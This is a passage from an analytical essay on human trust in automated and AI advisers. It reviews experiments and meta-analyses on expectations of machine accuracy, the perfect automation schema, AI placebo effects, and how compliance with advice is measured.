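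Expertise could explain the contrast, since the soldier had specialist training and the other human apparently did not. But participants in both experiments were told that their two advisers were equally accurate. If they believed this, expertise cannot have affected their choices by changing how many errors they expected. It would have to work in some other way, such as by making people more comfortable sharing responsibility with a trained soldier. The tasks also differed in their stakes and in what participants had to do, and either difference could explain the result without expertise.

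### How the task changes the preference

People sometimes prefer AI to human experts, so it is too simple to say as a general rule that they prefer AI to an ordinary person but not to an expert. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, a trade press report of a study in *Scientific Reports*, describes physicians reading chest X-rays with advice from an AI algorithm or a human expert. Both radiologists and doctors in internal and emergency medicine rated the AI's advice more highly than the expert's. This is the reverse of the Berlin result on a superficially similar task, although these physicians had read the advice and could use their own training to judge it. In finance, MIT Sloan (2025) notes that people readily turn to AI over human experts to forecast stock trends.

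In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose a "Capability–Personalization Framework". It predicts that people will prefer AI to a human when they think the AI is more capable than humans at the task and do not think the task requires attention to an individual's circumstances. If either condition fails, they prefer the human, so capability alone is not enough, as co-author Jackson Lu explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI*.

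Qin and colleagues tested the framework with a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, with over 80,000 participants, that compared preferences for AI and for humans in specific contexts. Coders rated how capable AI seemed in each context and how much the task needed personalisation. The pattern of preferences matched the framework. According to MIT Sloan, people tend to prefer AI's judgement for tasks such as predicting a product's sales and estimating the period of a painting. In a second meta-analysis, *From Tools to Agents*, Li, Lai and Wang (2025) used 287 effect sizes from over 119,000 people and also found that an AI's capability and the scope of its expertise influence whether people accept it.

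The framework helps to explain why the human's expertise matters only sometimes. If people compare the two advisers' capabilities, calling the human an expert makes the human seem more capable, and choosing a task that seems to suit computers does the same for the AI. People might then prefer an AI to a novice for reading X-rays, an expert to the AI for the same task, and the AI to an expert for forecasting stock prices. The framework may also explain some conflicting results in finance. Zhang and colleagues found more trust in highly expert humans, but they were studying financial advisers, who need to know about a client's savings and plans to give good advice. A share price forecast does not depend on the client.

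The Berlin experiments fit the framework less well. The chemical task involved no individual's circumstances, and its answer was a proportion of orange pixels, which a computer can count. Under the framework, participants should have preferred the AI unless they thought an experienced colleague would do the task better, yet they trusted the colleague more by 12 points. Loans involved the most personal information, but the human's lead over the AI was smallest there. The three gaps come from separate groups of people and may differ partly by chance, but they don't suggest that personal information increased the preference for a human. Individual attention should also matter more to people who are being assessed themselves, but participants leaned toward the machines in that situation.

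A meta-analysis of preferences is only indirect evidence about premise 1. Coders, not the studies' participants, rated capability, so the ratings do not show what participants expected before using a particular system. The preference data also combine behaviour and attitudes, according to the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*. And under the framework, a patient could expect an AI to miss fewer skin cancers than her doctor and still choose the doctor, because she wants someone to consider her medical history and talk to her about it. The meta-analysis would count her as averse to AI, although her forecast of errors would support premise 1.

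## The perfect automation schema and other sources of the expectation

A student who has never seen the contrast detector at work can base her forecast only on the experimenters' description of it and what she already believes about machines and people. Dzindolet and colleagues called such beliefs stereotypes, and later researchers have tried to work out what they contain.

The 1999 forecasts were 14 errors for the program and 46 for the previous participant. This gap could come from a high opinion of programs or a low opinion of other students. Premise 1 is about the gap, so a source of high expectations supports it only if it affects expectations of the machine and the human differently.

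### The perfect automation schema

In psychology, a schema is a framework of knowledge that people use to organise information about a subject. The perfect automation schema combines the belief that automation performs almost without error, which researchers call high expectations, with the belief that an aid that makes errors is broken, which they call all-or-none thinking.

People can have high expectations of automation without all-or-none thinking, or the reverse. Suppose one student in the soldier task expects the detector to make 4 errors in 200 slides. Her expectations are high, but she regards 4 errors as normal for a working program. Another student thinks that such a program either works and makes no errors, or is broken and does no better than guessing, which would mean about 100 errors. She considers the two equally likely, so she expects 50 errors on average. Her expectations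 of the detector are lower than those the 1999 students had of the previous participant, even though her thinking is entirely all-or-none.

Now the detector misses a soldier in plain view. The first student expected a few errors, so she has little reason to change her forecast. The neighbour decides the detector is broken and raises her forecast from 50 errors to 100.

*Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Huber, Lee and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first questionnaire for the schema. Other researchers usually cite the paper under the name of Stephanie Merritt, another of its authors. Four items on the questionnaire measure high expectations, such as "Automated systems rarely make mistakes", and three measure all-or-none thinking, such as "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken". In two studies, people answered the questionnaire, worked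 with imperfect automated aids and reported their trust. Scores on the two parts were only weakly related. People who scored higher on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after the aid made errors, but people who scored higher on high expectations did not.

The two students show this pattern, which does not fit easily with the usual account of premise 4, in which people are disappointed because they expect perfection. On that account, people with higher expectations should have lost more trust. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* credits the researchers who developed the idea with observing that people with stronger schemas lost more trust after errors. But Huber and colleagues, who created the first measure of the schema, described this link as a hypothesis. They concluded that all-or-none thinking may represent the schema best. If they are right, the schema mainly concerns how people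 react to errors, and something else must explain why people expect so few.

High expectations do seem to matter for overall trust in a system. In three later studies, people with higher expectations trusted the automation more, while all-or-none thinking showed no such relationship. Two of the studies used a human–robot interaction simulator. The third surveyed F-16 pilots about the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which is meant to stop an aircraft from flying into the ground. The pilots were judging real equipment, but any who had already flown with the system or heard colleagues talk about it were not reporting a first expectation.

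*Trust in the Danger Zone*, a study of robots that assess threats, found instead that people with more all-or-none thinking trusted the robot less. This may be because a robot judging threats from incomplete information is likely to make errors, which people who expect perfection won't tolerate. The neighbour in the soldier task would also fit this result, since she doubts the detector before it has made an error.

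Some of the inconsistency may come from the questionnaire. Gibson, Capiola and colleagues reported that its internal consistency was poor, meaning that people's answers to items about the same thing did not agree well. They wrote new items in one study and checked them in a second. Answers to the new items agreed better, but the revised scale was only about as good as the old one at predicting how trustworthy people found a system, whether they intended to rely on it and whether they endorsed its use. All three outcomes were self-reported, so the comparison did not test whether either scale predicts behaviour.

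Poor questions alone probably don't explain why the two parts are so weakly related. Carretta, Cucinelli and colleagues, in *Expectations of bank automation*, gave the 2015 questionnaire to 572 Italian adults, more than half of them aged 19 to 25. Its internal consistency was acceptable there. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when answers to a set of items agree, was 0.84 for high expectations and 0.70 for all-or-none thinking. The correlation between the two parts was 0.23. Measurement noise weakens correlations, and the standard correction divides by the square root of the product of the two alphas:

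0.23 / √(0.84 × 0.70) ≈ 0.30

Even with noise-free questions, someone's score on one part would account for only about 9% of the variation in the other.

### Whether the schema explains the expectation

It is nearly circular to say that people expect few errors from a new aid because they have a perfect automation schema, since the schema is itself little more than an expectation that automation makes few errors. A more informative approach would be to measure people's general beliefs about automation and then test whether these predict their forecasts for a particular aid.

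Similarly, participants in the Italian survey rated whether, compared with bank employees, automated banking systems are perfect, rarely make mistakes and are preferable because of their lower error rates. Each extra point on the five-point scale of high expectations went with an extra 0.64 points on this rating, while all-or-none thinking had no clear effect. Some of the link probably comes from overlap between the questions, because participants had also rated whether automated systems in general rarely make mistakes.

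Carretta and colleagues also tried to show that the schema causes the expectation. They used how often people go online as an indirect source of variation in the schema. This works only if internet use affects views of bank automation through the schema alone. But people who are often online probably do more of their banking there, which could shape their views directly.

The survey is more useful as evidence of how common the schema is. The Italians' average score for high expectations was 3.05 out of 5, almost exactly the midpoint, so the typical respondent did not think automation was close to perfect. By contrast, *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* states that people who have not observed a system "commonly assume that machines are perfect". The Italians may have been thinking of systems they had already used, and could have expected more from an unfamiliar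 one.

Researchers also use the schema to explain the opposite mistake. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, possibly because they expected it to be flawless. This is plausible, but if the schema can explain both forecasts that are too high and later estimates that are too low, it will fit almost any result unless researchers measure it separately in the same people. Rieger and colleagues also point out that the evidence for the schema is contradictory.

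*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) suggests that people see automation as more consistent than humans and more focused on performance, which may help explain why machines seem so accurate. For example, boredom doesn't affect a detector's performance by slide 150. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a program that can't recognise soldiers lying down will miss every one of them.

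*Calibrating workers' trust* suggests that people also expect automation to work well because they focus on what they stand to gain, such as an easier task or an answer they don't have. Its example is ChatGPT, whose users trusted its output before discovering that it sometimes invented references. The same hope could make people too trusting of a knowledgeable friend, so it doesn't explain why they would expect more of a machine than of a person.

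### Propensity to trust and implicit attitudes

Some people trust automated systems more readily than others, whatever the system. In *Why do users trust algorithms?*, Cabiddu, Moi and colleagues (2022) reviewed 72 articles and listed this propensity to trust as one of six influences on trust in AI algorithms, including familiarity and social influence. They also described initial trust in technology as fragile, because it rests on a first experience or on what other people say.

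Researchers often measure propensity separately from the schema. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022), for example, participants answered six items about propensity and seven about the schema. But the two can be hard to tell apart. One item in the questionnaire reproduced in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) asks whether automated systems generally work well, which is very close to asking whether they rarely make mistakes. Gibson and colleagues note that the 2015 paper discusses high expectations as something closer to propensity than to the schema.

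Other items in the questionnaire are about caution, such as whether people should be careful with unfamiliar automated systems. A cautious person can predict that the detector will make only 14 errors and still want to check its answers.

In Körber's model, on which this questionnaire is based, propensity is a moderator (*Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale*, 2024), meaning that it changes how strongly a system's perceived qualities, such as its reliability, affect trust in it. Two people could then make the same forecast, and the one with the higher propensity would trust the detector more. Propensity would be a source of trust but not of the expectation. However, it seems to be related to the expectation too. A 2026 study found that each extra point of propensity, on a scale from 1 to 5, went with a prior expectation 8.43 points higher out of 100.

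A high propensity to trust automation doesn't show that someone trusts machines more than people. Questions about automated systems don't measure trust in human advisers, and a person who trusts machines easily may trust people easily too.

Questionnaires also depend on what people can and will report. Implicit attitudes are quick positive or negative associations that people may not notice or mention. Researchers usually infer them from reaction times, such as how fast someone sorts pictures of machines and pleasant words with the same key. A student with positive associations might give a cautious forecast and still lean toward the detector's answer when deciding. Implicit attitudes may therefore explain early behaviour better than they explain stated forecasts. If the test compares machines with people, a score favouring machines could also reflect a less favourable attitude toward people.

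### The belief that machines are objective and precise

The "machine heuristic" is a rule of thumb that whatever comes from a machine is accurate and unbiased. According to *A multilevel framework for AI governance* (2023), Sundar and Kim used it in 2019 to explain why people in some settings entrust personal information to machines more readily than to other people. Simple cues that a machine is at work are enough to bring accuracy, objectivity and neutrality to mind. The heuristic is a better explanation than the schema in one respect, because it includes a trigger that researchers can add or remove. The name "contrast detector" may have been such a cue in 1999.

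However, handing over personal information is very different from forecasting errors. Someone may prefer to type her card number into a machine because a person might steal it, without having any view on machines' accuracy. Objectivity also differs from accuracy, since an impartial judge can still be wrong half the time. In the soldier task, there was no reason for either the program or the previous participant to favour "present" over "absent", so a belief in machines' precision would affect the forecasts much more than a belief in their objectivity. Objectivity matters more for loans. The Berlin participants preferred a machine to judge their own application, even though they trusted the human adviser more.

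*Are you aware of what you are watching?* (2022), a study of online video recommendations, measured the machine heuristic with three items from earlier work: that machines are more objective than humans, that they make better ethical decisions than humans, and that their decisions do not harm others. Cronbach's alpha was only 0.56, so agreement with one item only weakly predicted agreement with the others, and the heuristic may be several beliefs rather than one.

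The first two items compare machines directly with humans, so people can agree with these items because they think well of machines or badly of humans. Either opinion would widen the gap that premise 1 describes, but only a good opinion of machines would raise the forecast for the program itself.

### The label "AI"

If the word "AI" raises expectations, people should expect more from a system with that label even when the system does nothing. Researchers have tested this in placebo experiments that use a sham AI.

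In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) asked people online to unscramble letters into words and analysed results from 255 participants. They told one group that the difficulty of the puzzles would not be adjusted, another that the puzzles would get easier after errors and harder after correct answers, and a third that an AI would read their heart rate and emotions through a webcam and choose puzzles to suit. Everyone actually got the same 20 puzzles in random order. Before starting, participants rated whether they would do better than the other groups.

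The group with the error rule expected to perform better than the group with no adjustment expected to (r = 0.24, a fairly small effect). The webcam group's advantage was smaller and could be due to chance (r = 0.135, p = 0.086). Kosch and colleagues say in their introduction that both descriptions raised expectations, but the test clearly supports this only for the error rule. The webcam system, with its neural network, sounded much more like AI, but participants may have found the simple rule easier to believe or disliked the idea of a camera watching them. In a second experiment, 100 people solved puzzles both with and without the supposed webcam AI. They rated their own performance more highly with it, but their error rates did not differ significantly.

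*AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger effect in a laboratory experiment. A letter flashed on a screen for about 50 milliseconds, and participants decided which of two similar letters, such as E and F, it had been. Each of the 64 participants did 400 trials. An AI was supposedly adjusting the pace to their stress levels in half of the trials and switched off in the other half. About half of the participants had read that the AI was reliable and improved performance, and the rest had read that it was unreliable and made performance worse.

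Participants estimated how many of 200 letters they would get right, and estimated again afterwards. Averaged over both times, the estimates were 142 with the AI "on" and 130 with it "off". The average difference was about half the standard deviation of that difference across participants (*d<sub>z</sub>* = 0.53). Whether they had read the positive or the negative description made no detectable difference to the estimates. They actually got about 180 right with the AI "on" and 179 with it "off".

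Kloft and colleagues call this an "AI performance bias" and describe it as robust to negative descriptions, but their own follow-up casts doubt on that robustness. Ninety people read only the negative description online. Of these, 44 could continue whether or not they had understood it, and they expected to get about 20 more letters right with the AI on. The other 46 first had to answer questions about the description correctly. They expected an advantage of only about 3 letters, which could be due to chance, although they remained mildly optimistic about their speed and overall performance. Most of the bias in the forecast of correct answers, the measure closest to premise 1, disappeared once people had understood the description. The laboratory result may therefore partly reflect people skimming the instructions, as many people also do with new systems outside the laboratory.

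The participants' explanations suggest that they drew on beliefs about AI in general. One expected the AI to help because "it will be programmed to do the task, and I am not". Of the 90 explanations they gave for their performance ratings, 41 expressed trust in AI or an expectation that it would help, and 29 expressed uncertainty.

An AI label can raise expectations even for a familiar device. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people expected to perform better with a computer mouse when its label suggested AI support. The label did not improve their measured performance or their own ratings of it. Such a label may have less effect on other kinds of AI. Cabiddu and colleagues, summarising earlier work, report that trust in chatbots and in AI built into other software tends to start high, while trust in robots starts low.

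The placebo experiments show that people expect to do better with AI than without it, which is not the comparison in premise 1. None of the supposed AI systems gave advice, participants forecast their own performance rather than the machine's, and there was no human helper. If Kloft's participants had heard that a trained operator was adjusting the pace, they might still have expected 142 correct answers. Like high expectations and propensity to trust, the AI label can raise the forecast for a machine without affecting its expected advantage over a person. Beliefs that machines are more consistent or precise than people do concern that advantage, but they may come as much from a low opinion of people as from a high opinion of machines.

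Kloft and colleagues suggest comparing the sham AI with a sham human operator in future work. They cite an experiment by Ragot and others that compared the two labels. People rated AI-generated art less favourably when it was labelled as the work of AI than when it was labelled as the work of a human. The result shows that the label "AI" can count against a system when the alternative is a person, although judging art has little in common with finding soldiers on a hillside.

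## How an expectation becomes a decision to follow advice

Whether someone follows a program she expects to make few errors may depend on how well she thinks she would do alone. Dzindolet and colleagues built their model of automation use on this comparison, in which a person estimates both the aid's reliability and her own. In the model, the aid's perceived utility is high if she thinks it is more accurate than she is, and low if less accurate.

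Bias toward automation can inflate a person's estimate of the aid, and self-serving biases can inflate her estimate of herself. As examples of self-serving biases, Dzindolet and colleagues cite findings that people overestimate how many tasks they can finish in a given time, are overconfident in negotiations and exaggerate their contributions to group work. Because the two kinds of bias have opposite effects on reliance, the model alone does not predict whether newcomers will rely on an aid too much or too little.

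Suppose two students both expect the contrast detector to be right on 93% of slides, the average forecast in 1999. Working alone, the first expects to be right on 80% and the second on 95%. The detector seems 13 points better to the first student and 2 points worse to the second, so only the first has reason to defer to it. If the advice came instead from the previous participant, whom students expected to be right on 77%, neither student would have reason to defer, because even the first thinks she is 3 points better.

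Switching from the person to the program therefore raises the adviser's perceived utility by 16 points for both students, as premise 2 predicts, but changes only one student's decision. A third student who rated herself at 70% would defer to either adviser. The expected advantage of machines over people changes the decisions only of those who rate themselves between their forecasts for the two advisers.

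Dzindolet and colleagues use the model to explain why people rely more on a better aid in some experiments but not in others. Someone who rates her own accuracy at 80% has no more reason to defer to a detector that is 75% accurate than to one that is 60% accurate. This could explain why the students with more accurate detectors did not rely on them more, but many of them should still have deferred to a 90% detector. Without the students' ratings of their own accuracy, the model is consistent with either result.

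The main support for the idea that people decide whether to use automation by comparing its ability with their own came from experiments by Lee and Moray in the early 1990s. Participants ran a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days, and could control each of its three subsystems by hand or automatically. Their use of automation was related to how they rated its ability relative to their own. They rarely switched between manual and automatic control during a session, even after a subsystem failed, which suggests that an early comparison could have lasting effects. But participants gave their ratings at the end of each session, so choosing to run a subsystem by hand for two hours might have made them more confident in their own ability.

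### Face matching and the estimate of oneself

The more recent *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) studied face matching, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Its 160 American participants judged 40 pairs alone, then another 40 with the answers of a simulated facial recognition system on the screen. The researchers truthfully told them that the system was right 95% of the time. Before the second set, participants rated their trust in the system and their confidence in themselves, and estimated the accuracy of both. They had already seen three example answers from the system, one of them wrong, so the ratings reflected very early impressions rather than expectations formed before seeing any of its answers.

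Participants who expected the system to be more accurate tended to rate it higher relative to themselves, as premise 2 requires (correlation 0.35). Some of this correlation is arithmetic, because the relative rating is the system's expected accuracy minus the participant's estimate of their own. The relative rating correlated much more strongly with participants' estimates of their own accuracy (−0.78), so how useful the system seemed depended mostly on how accurate people thought they were. This may be because everyone had heard the same accuracy figure for the system. Opinions of an aid with unknown accuracy would probably vary more.

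The participants underestimated their own ability. They matched 82% of the first 40 pairs correctly, but afterwards estimated their unaided accuracy at 64% on average. They estimated the system's accuracy at 88%, so they thought it was about 24 percentage points better than they were, when the real gap was about 13. This is the opposite of the self-serving bias in Dzindolet and colleagues' model. People may well overrate themselves on other tasks, but the experiment shows that a newcomer can also defer to an aid because she underestimates her own ability.

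To see whether these beliefs mattered, Carragher and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement each person achieved with the system. Someone who went from 14 errors to 7, for example, had achieved half of it. This measure correlated with trust in the system at 0.18 and with self-confidence at −0.17. It correlated more strongly with trust minus self-confidence, at 0.32, which supports the idea that people weigh one against the other.

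The accuracy estimates, which are closer to the forecasts in premise 1, support it less. Estimates of the system's accuracy alone correlated with improvement at 0.25, and subtracting people's estimates of their own accuracy raised the correlation only to 0.27. Other results are mixed. Wiczorek and Meyer found that self-confidence had no effect among practised users, but in a 2026 study it reduced delegation, while belief in an AI increased it.

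Improvement is an indirect measure of compliance. Following an aid that is right 95% of the time usually improves performance, but following it when it is wrong leads to errors. The 130 participants who said they trusted the system improved by a median of 10 percentage points, compared with 6.25 for the 30 who did not, but they were worse at correcting its mistakes. They got an average of 1.06 right of the two pairs on which the system erred, while the distrustful participants got 1.33. Both groups had got nearly 1.6 out of 2 right on comparable pairs without the system.

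Carragher and colleagues also reanalysed data from 101 people in earlier experiments and found similar results. These people had answered the accuracy questions after using the system, so those it had helped had good reason to rate it highly. The newer experiment avoids this problem, but it still shows only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign people to high or low expectations. A careful participant might both take the 95% figure seriously and make good use of the system's answers.

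The model explains less well what people did once they believed the system was better. Before using it, 134 of the 160 participants thought it would be more accurate than they were, but only 8 accepted all of its answers. Participants averaged 91% accuracy with its help, but would have reached 95% by always agreeing with it. They seem to have expected a shortfall, since 127 of them predicted that they would score below 95%. Ignorance of the system's accuracy is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers excluded anyone who could not pick out the 95% figure at the end.

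Thinking that the system is better overall may influence how often a person defers to it, but it does not determine each decision, because she may still trust her own judgement on a particular pair. This can be sensible if she can tell easy pairs from hard ones, and 15 participants did get all 40 pairs right. For the average participant, though, overruling the system caused more errors than it prevented.

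### Staking coupons on one's own answers

In the coupon experiments, students could act on an overall comparison between themselves and the detector by choosing whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's. Of those who learned that the detector had been far more accurate, 81% still chose their own answers. In a related study by Moes and others, 67% of students ignored an automated aid after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had.

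According to the model, the students should have perceived the aid's utility as high after this feedback. Either they did not consider the figures a good guide, or they did and knowingly chose the worse option, which Beck and colleagues would call an action error.

The students' written reasons suggest that both happened. In one of the experiments, 23% wrote that they trusted themselves more than the aid. This fits the model, since a student who thinks she is better than the aid has no reason to use its answers. Others appealed to fairness, including one who wrote that whatever they earned should reflect their own performance. This student could have judged the detector accurately and still refused its help. Dzindolet and colleagues' model allows for this by treating a moral obligation to rely on oneself as a separate influence, alongside perceived utility and the wish to feel in control.

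A different group had learned that they and their aid made about the same number of errors. Of these students, 71% explained that they would not earn more by relying on the aid. They were right, so their choice does not show that people reject a superior aid. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that they kept their own answers because this gave them an illusion of control. That is possible, but since both options paid the same, even a slight preference of any kind would have been enough to decide the choice.

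The stakes were also low for the students with the better detector, because only ten slides counted and each correct answer earned $0.50 worth of cafeteria food. If a student had been right on 80% of slides and the detector on 90%, switching to the detector's answers would have raised the student's expected winnings from $4.00 to $4.50. Many people might give up 50 cents to have their reward depend on their own work.

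Dzindolet and colleagues predict that larger rewards or penalties would have reduced disuse, but elsewhere in the same report they predict that high stakes make people work harder and rely on automation less. They mention interviews in which some Gulf War soldiers said they had turned off their automated systems. The coupon experiments cannot show which prediction is right, because they did not vary the reward.

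Perceived accuracy still seems to have had some influence. In a 2000 follow-up, some of the same researchers found that students underused the detector less when they got feedback on its superior performance, whether after each slide, at the end, or both.

### Expecting more of the machine but using it less

In three experiments with nearly 275 students, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) found that students tended to rely on themselves whether their aid was an automated detector or the previous participant. Their self-reports favoured the automated aids, but their performance showed that they were more likely to disuse automated aids than human ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if higher expectations led people to follow an aid.

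The 2002 results probably don't come from new experiments. The 2001 report's cited source for the error forecasts and coupon choices is a manuscript on the disuse of human and automated aids, which the same four researchers had submitted to the same journal in 1999. The 2002 results should therefore count as a fuller account of that evidence, not a replication.

The researchers explain the discrepancy by assuming that people have a perfect automation schema. A student who expects the detector to be nearly perfect notices when it misses a soldier, concludes that it is unreliable and stops using it. She expects mistakes from another student, so the same miss has little effect. This assumption fits the results, but when Stephanie Merritt and her colleagues first measured the schema, in 2015, people with higher expectations did not lose more trust after errors. If the schema explains the discrepancy,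 it would have to be mostly through all-or-none thinking.

Correcting an overly optimistic forecast can explain why students came to treat the aids equally, but not why they disused the program more. Suppose both advisers actually made 40 errors. Students who had expected 14 from the program and 46 from the person would revise both forecasts toward 40, which would remove the program's advantage but not put it at a disadvantage.

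The kind of error might matter as well as the number. Carragher and colleagues cite work by Madhavan and others suggesting that errors obvious to a person can lead to general distrust of a system. A program that missed a soldier in plain view could seem worse than a person who missed only well-hidden ones, even if both made the same number of errors. But the kind of error cannot explain the difference if the experimenters gave both groups the same answers and changed only the label.

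Competition is another possible explanation, and it does not depend on expected accuracy. In *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009) hypothesised that people become less willing to use automation as they invest more in their own unaided performance. They call this a John Henry effect, after the American folk hero who raced a steam drill. A student who has worked through 200 slides and rated her confidence on each has invested considerable effort, and she might enjoy beating a computer more than beating another student. She could therefore reject the detector even if she believed it was better than the previous participant.

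Students with human aids were much more likely than students with automated ones to cite a duty to rely on themselves. This feeling about fairness should have increased disuse of the human aids, so whatever made students avoid the automated detector had to outweigh it.

The results are only limited evidence against premise 2. At least at the start, the students may well have rated the detector more favourably, relative to themselves, than they rated the previous participant. But the results undermine the assumption that this comparison still controlled their behaviour after they had seen the aid at work.

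### Seeing the advice before or after judging

In the coupon experiments, students committed to an answer before they saw the aid's. Many real aids give their answer before the user decides. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet, 2001) describes devices that send a microwave or laser signal to a possible target and identify it as a friend if the signal comes back. A gunner would want that answer before deciding whether to fire.

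When students in the soldier task saw the detector's answer first, they erred with probability 0.27 if the detector was wrong and 0.13 if it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute this gap to students using the advice as a shortcut, but a student who follows the detector only when she should can show the same kind of gap.

Suppose a student sees half of the slides clearly and is right on 98% of those. She is right on only 62% of the other half, so her accuracy without the detector is 80%. The detector is right on 90% of both kinds, and she knows which kind she is looking at. Her best policy is to trust herself on the clear slides and the detector on the rest.

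| | Clear slides | Unclear slides | All slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her error rate when the detector is wrong | 2% | 100% | 51% |
| Her error rate when the detector is right | 2% | 0% | 1% |

She is wrong on 6% of slides overall, compared with 20% if she worked alone and 10% for the detector. Yet by the measure Dzindolet and colleagues used, misuse would be 0.51 and disuse 0.01, a far wider gap than the one they found.

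The real students may even have relied on the best detector too little. If the same average error rates applied to the group whose detector was right 90% of the time, those students were wrong on about 14% of slides:

0.10 × 0.27 + 0.90 × 0.13 = 0.144

If they had followed the detector every time, they would have been wrong 10% of the time. This is a rough calculation, because Dzindolet and colleagues derived their error rates from a signal detection analysis, not from a count of wrong answers. With the 60% detector, the same calculation gives an error rate of about 19%, much lower than the 40% from always following it. We would need to know how well that group could have done without the detector to say whether they relied on it too much.

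A better test of misuse compares people with an ideal user who combines both sources of information as well as possible. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, took this approach, comparing the performance of people using a 93% reliable aid with the predictions of seven statistical models. They note that people with aids often do worse than an ideal model predicts. According to *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, which describes a similar comparison, users tend to disregard the advice of imperfect aids even when it might help. This disuse is hard to reconcile with the idea that people generally follow whatever answer is on the screen.

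Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, compared the effects of seeing advice before and after making a judgement. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases with witness statements pointing to guilt or innocence. A supposed AI rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low. This rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group confirmed or changed the AI's rating and then gave their own judgement of high, medium or low. The other group judged first and then saw the AI's rating.

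In the third case, 66% of those who judged before seeing any advice gave the answer that the witness statements supported. Once they had seen the advice and could confirm or change their answer, only 43% did. Among those who had seen the AI's mistake before judging, 37% gave that answer. The two groups' final decisions therefore differed by only 6 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

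Only 10 of the 74 people who judged first and 15 of the 76 who saw the AI first adopted its wrong answer. With the AI's assessment in front of them, nearly half of each group chose "medium". If we measured only compliance, we would conclude that most people resisted the AI, although its mistake had moved many of them away from the answer the witnesses supported. Moving to the middle may have been reasonable, since nobody had told them how accurate the AI was.

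A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, gave similar results. When the AI was wrong, people who had already seen its assessment were less accurate in rating the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. For example, when the witnesses pointed to innocence, the average rating was 28 among these people and 18 among those who had not yet seen the assessment. But 24% of those who saw the assessment first and 21% of those who judged first followed the AI in at least one of the three cases where it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.

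Order may matter more in other tasks. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and others in which people had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who made their own choice first followed the AI's wrong advice less often than those who saw the advice first. The criminal cases may have been too clear-cut for many people to follow a wrong assessment in either order. Agudo and colleagues acknowledge that more ambiguous statements would probably have increased compliance.

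The researchers modelled their task on RisCanvi, a system that assesses prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. Officials there see the system's assessment first and reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. This figure doesn't show how much of their agreement comes from seeing the assessment first.

Agudo and colleagues asked participants in the first experiment how confident they were in themselves and in the AI before they saw any cases. Neither rating affected the results, so the researchers dropped the questions from the second experiment. This is only weak evidence against perceived utility as an explanation of early compliance. Each participant saw just one wrong assessment and only 25 people followed it, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of confidence.

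## Compliance in the first trials

Agudo and colleagues told all participants that the wrong assessments came from an AI. Nobody received the same assessments from a person, so the experiments cannot show whether people would have followed a human adviser more or less often. Premise 3 is about this difference, but only in the first few decisions. Testing it requires a measure of compliance that leaves out the answers people would have given anyway.

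### Measuring how far people follow advice

Suppose someone choosing between two answers is right 70% of the time without help, and an aid is right 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they would agree by chance 66% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1).

Now suppose she sees the aid's answers and agrees with them 83% of the time. Without the aid's influence they would have disagreed in 34% of cases, so she has switched to the aid's answer in half of those:

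(0.83 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) = 0.5

An agreement rate of 83% sounds like very high compliance, but this person rejects the aid every second time it contradicts her.

The calculation assumes that the two sets of errors are unrelated, which is often false because some cases are hard for everyone. If she were wrong on every case that the aid got wrong, they would agree 80% of the time even if the aid had no influence on her. Agreement of 83% would then mean that she had switched in only 15% of their disagreements.

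Studies that look only at cases where the aid is wrong also need a baseline, because people sometimes give the same wrong answer on their own. Some researchers assume that all such agreement comes from the aid. In the example with unrelated errors, she would give the aid's wrong answer 30% of the time by herself. If she switches to the aid's answer in half of the disagreements, she agrees with it 65% of the time, and nearly half of that agreement would have happened without the aid.

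A more direct method is to ask people for an answer before and after showing them the advice, then count how often they switch when the advice conflicts with their first answer. Committing to an answer first may make people less willing to change it, but this reluctance should be the same whatever the source of the advice.

For numerical estimates, researchers can also measure how far someone moves. The weight of advice is:

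(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a person first guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, is advised that he weighs 163 and settles on 152, the weight given to the advice is 9/20, or 0.45. The measure is undefined when the first guess equals the advice and unstable when the two are close. An average of 0.5 can mean either that everyone moved halfway to the advice or that half the people adopted it completely and the rest ignored it. An expectation about the adviser could affect whether people use the advice without affecting how far those who use it move toward it.

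### Isolating the effect of a prior expectation

To test premise 3 properly, researchers should ask participants to forecast the adviser's accuracy before they see any advice, present identical advice under an automated and a human label, and separately analyse the first decision, made before any feedback.

If a machine's advice differs from a human's, people may follow it more because it is more accurate or better argued. The forecast helps distinguish higher expectations of the machine from scruples about using another person's work.

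Asking participants for a forecast may draw their attention to the adviser's accuracy and change how they behave. A careful experimenter would therefore skip the question for some participants and compare their behaviour with that of the others.

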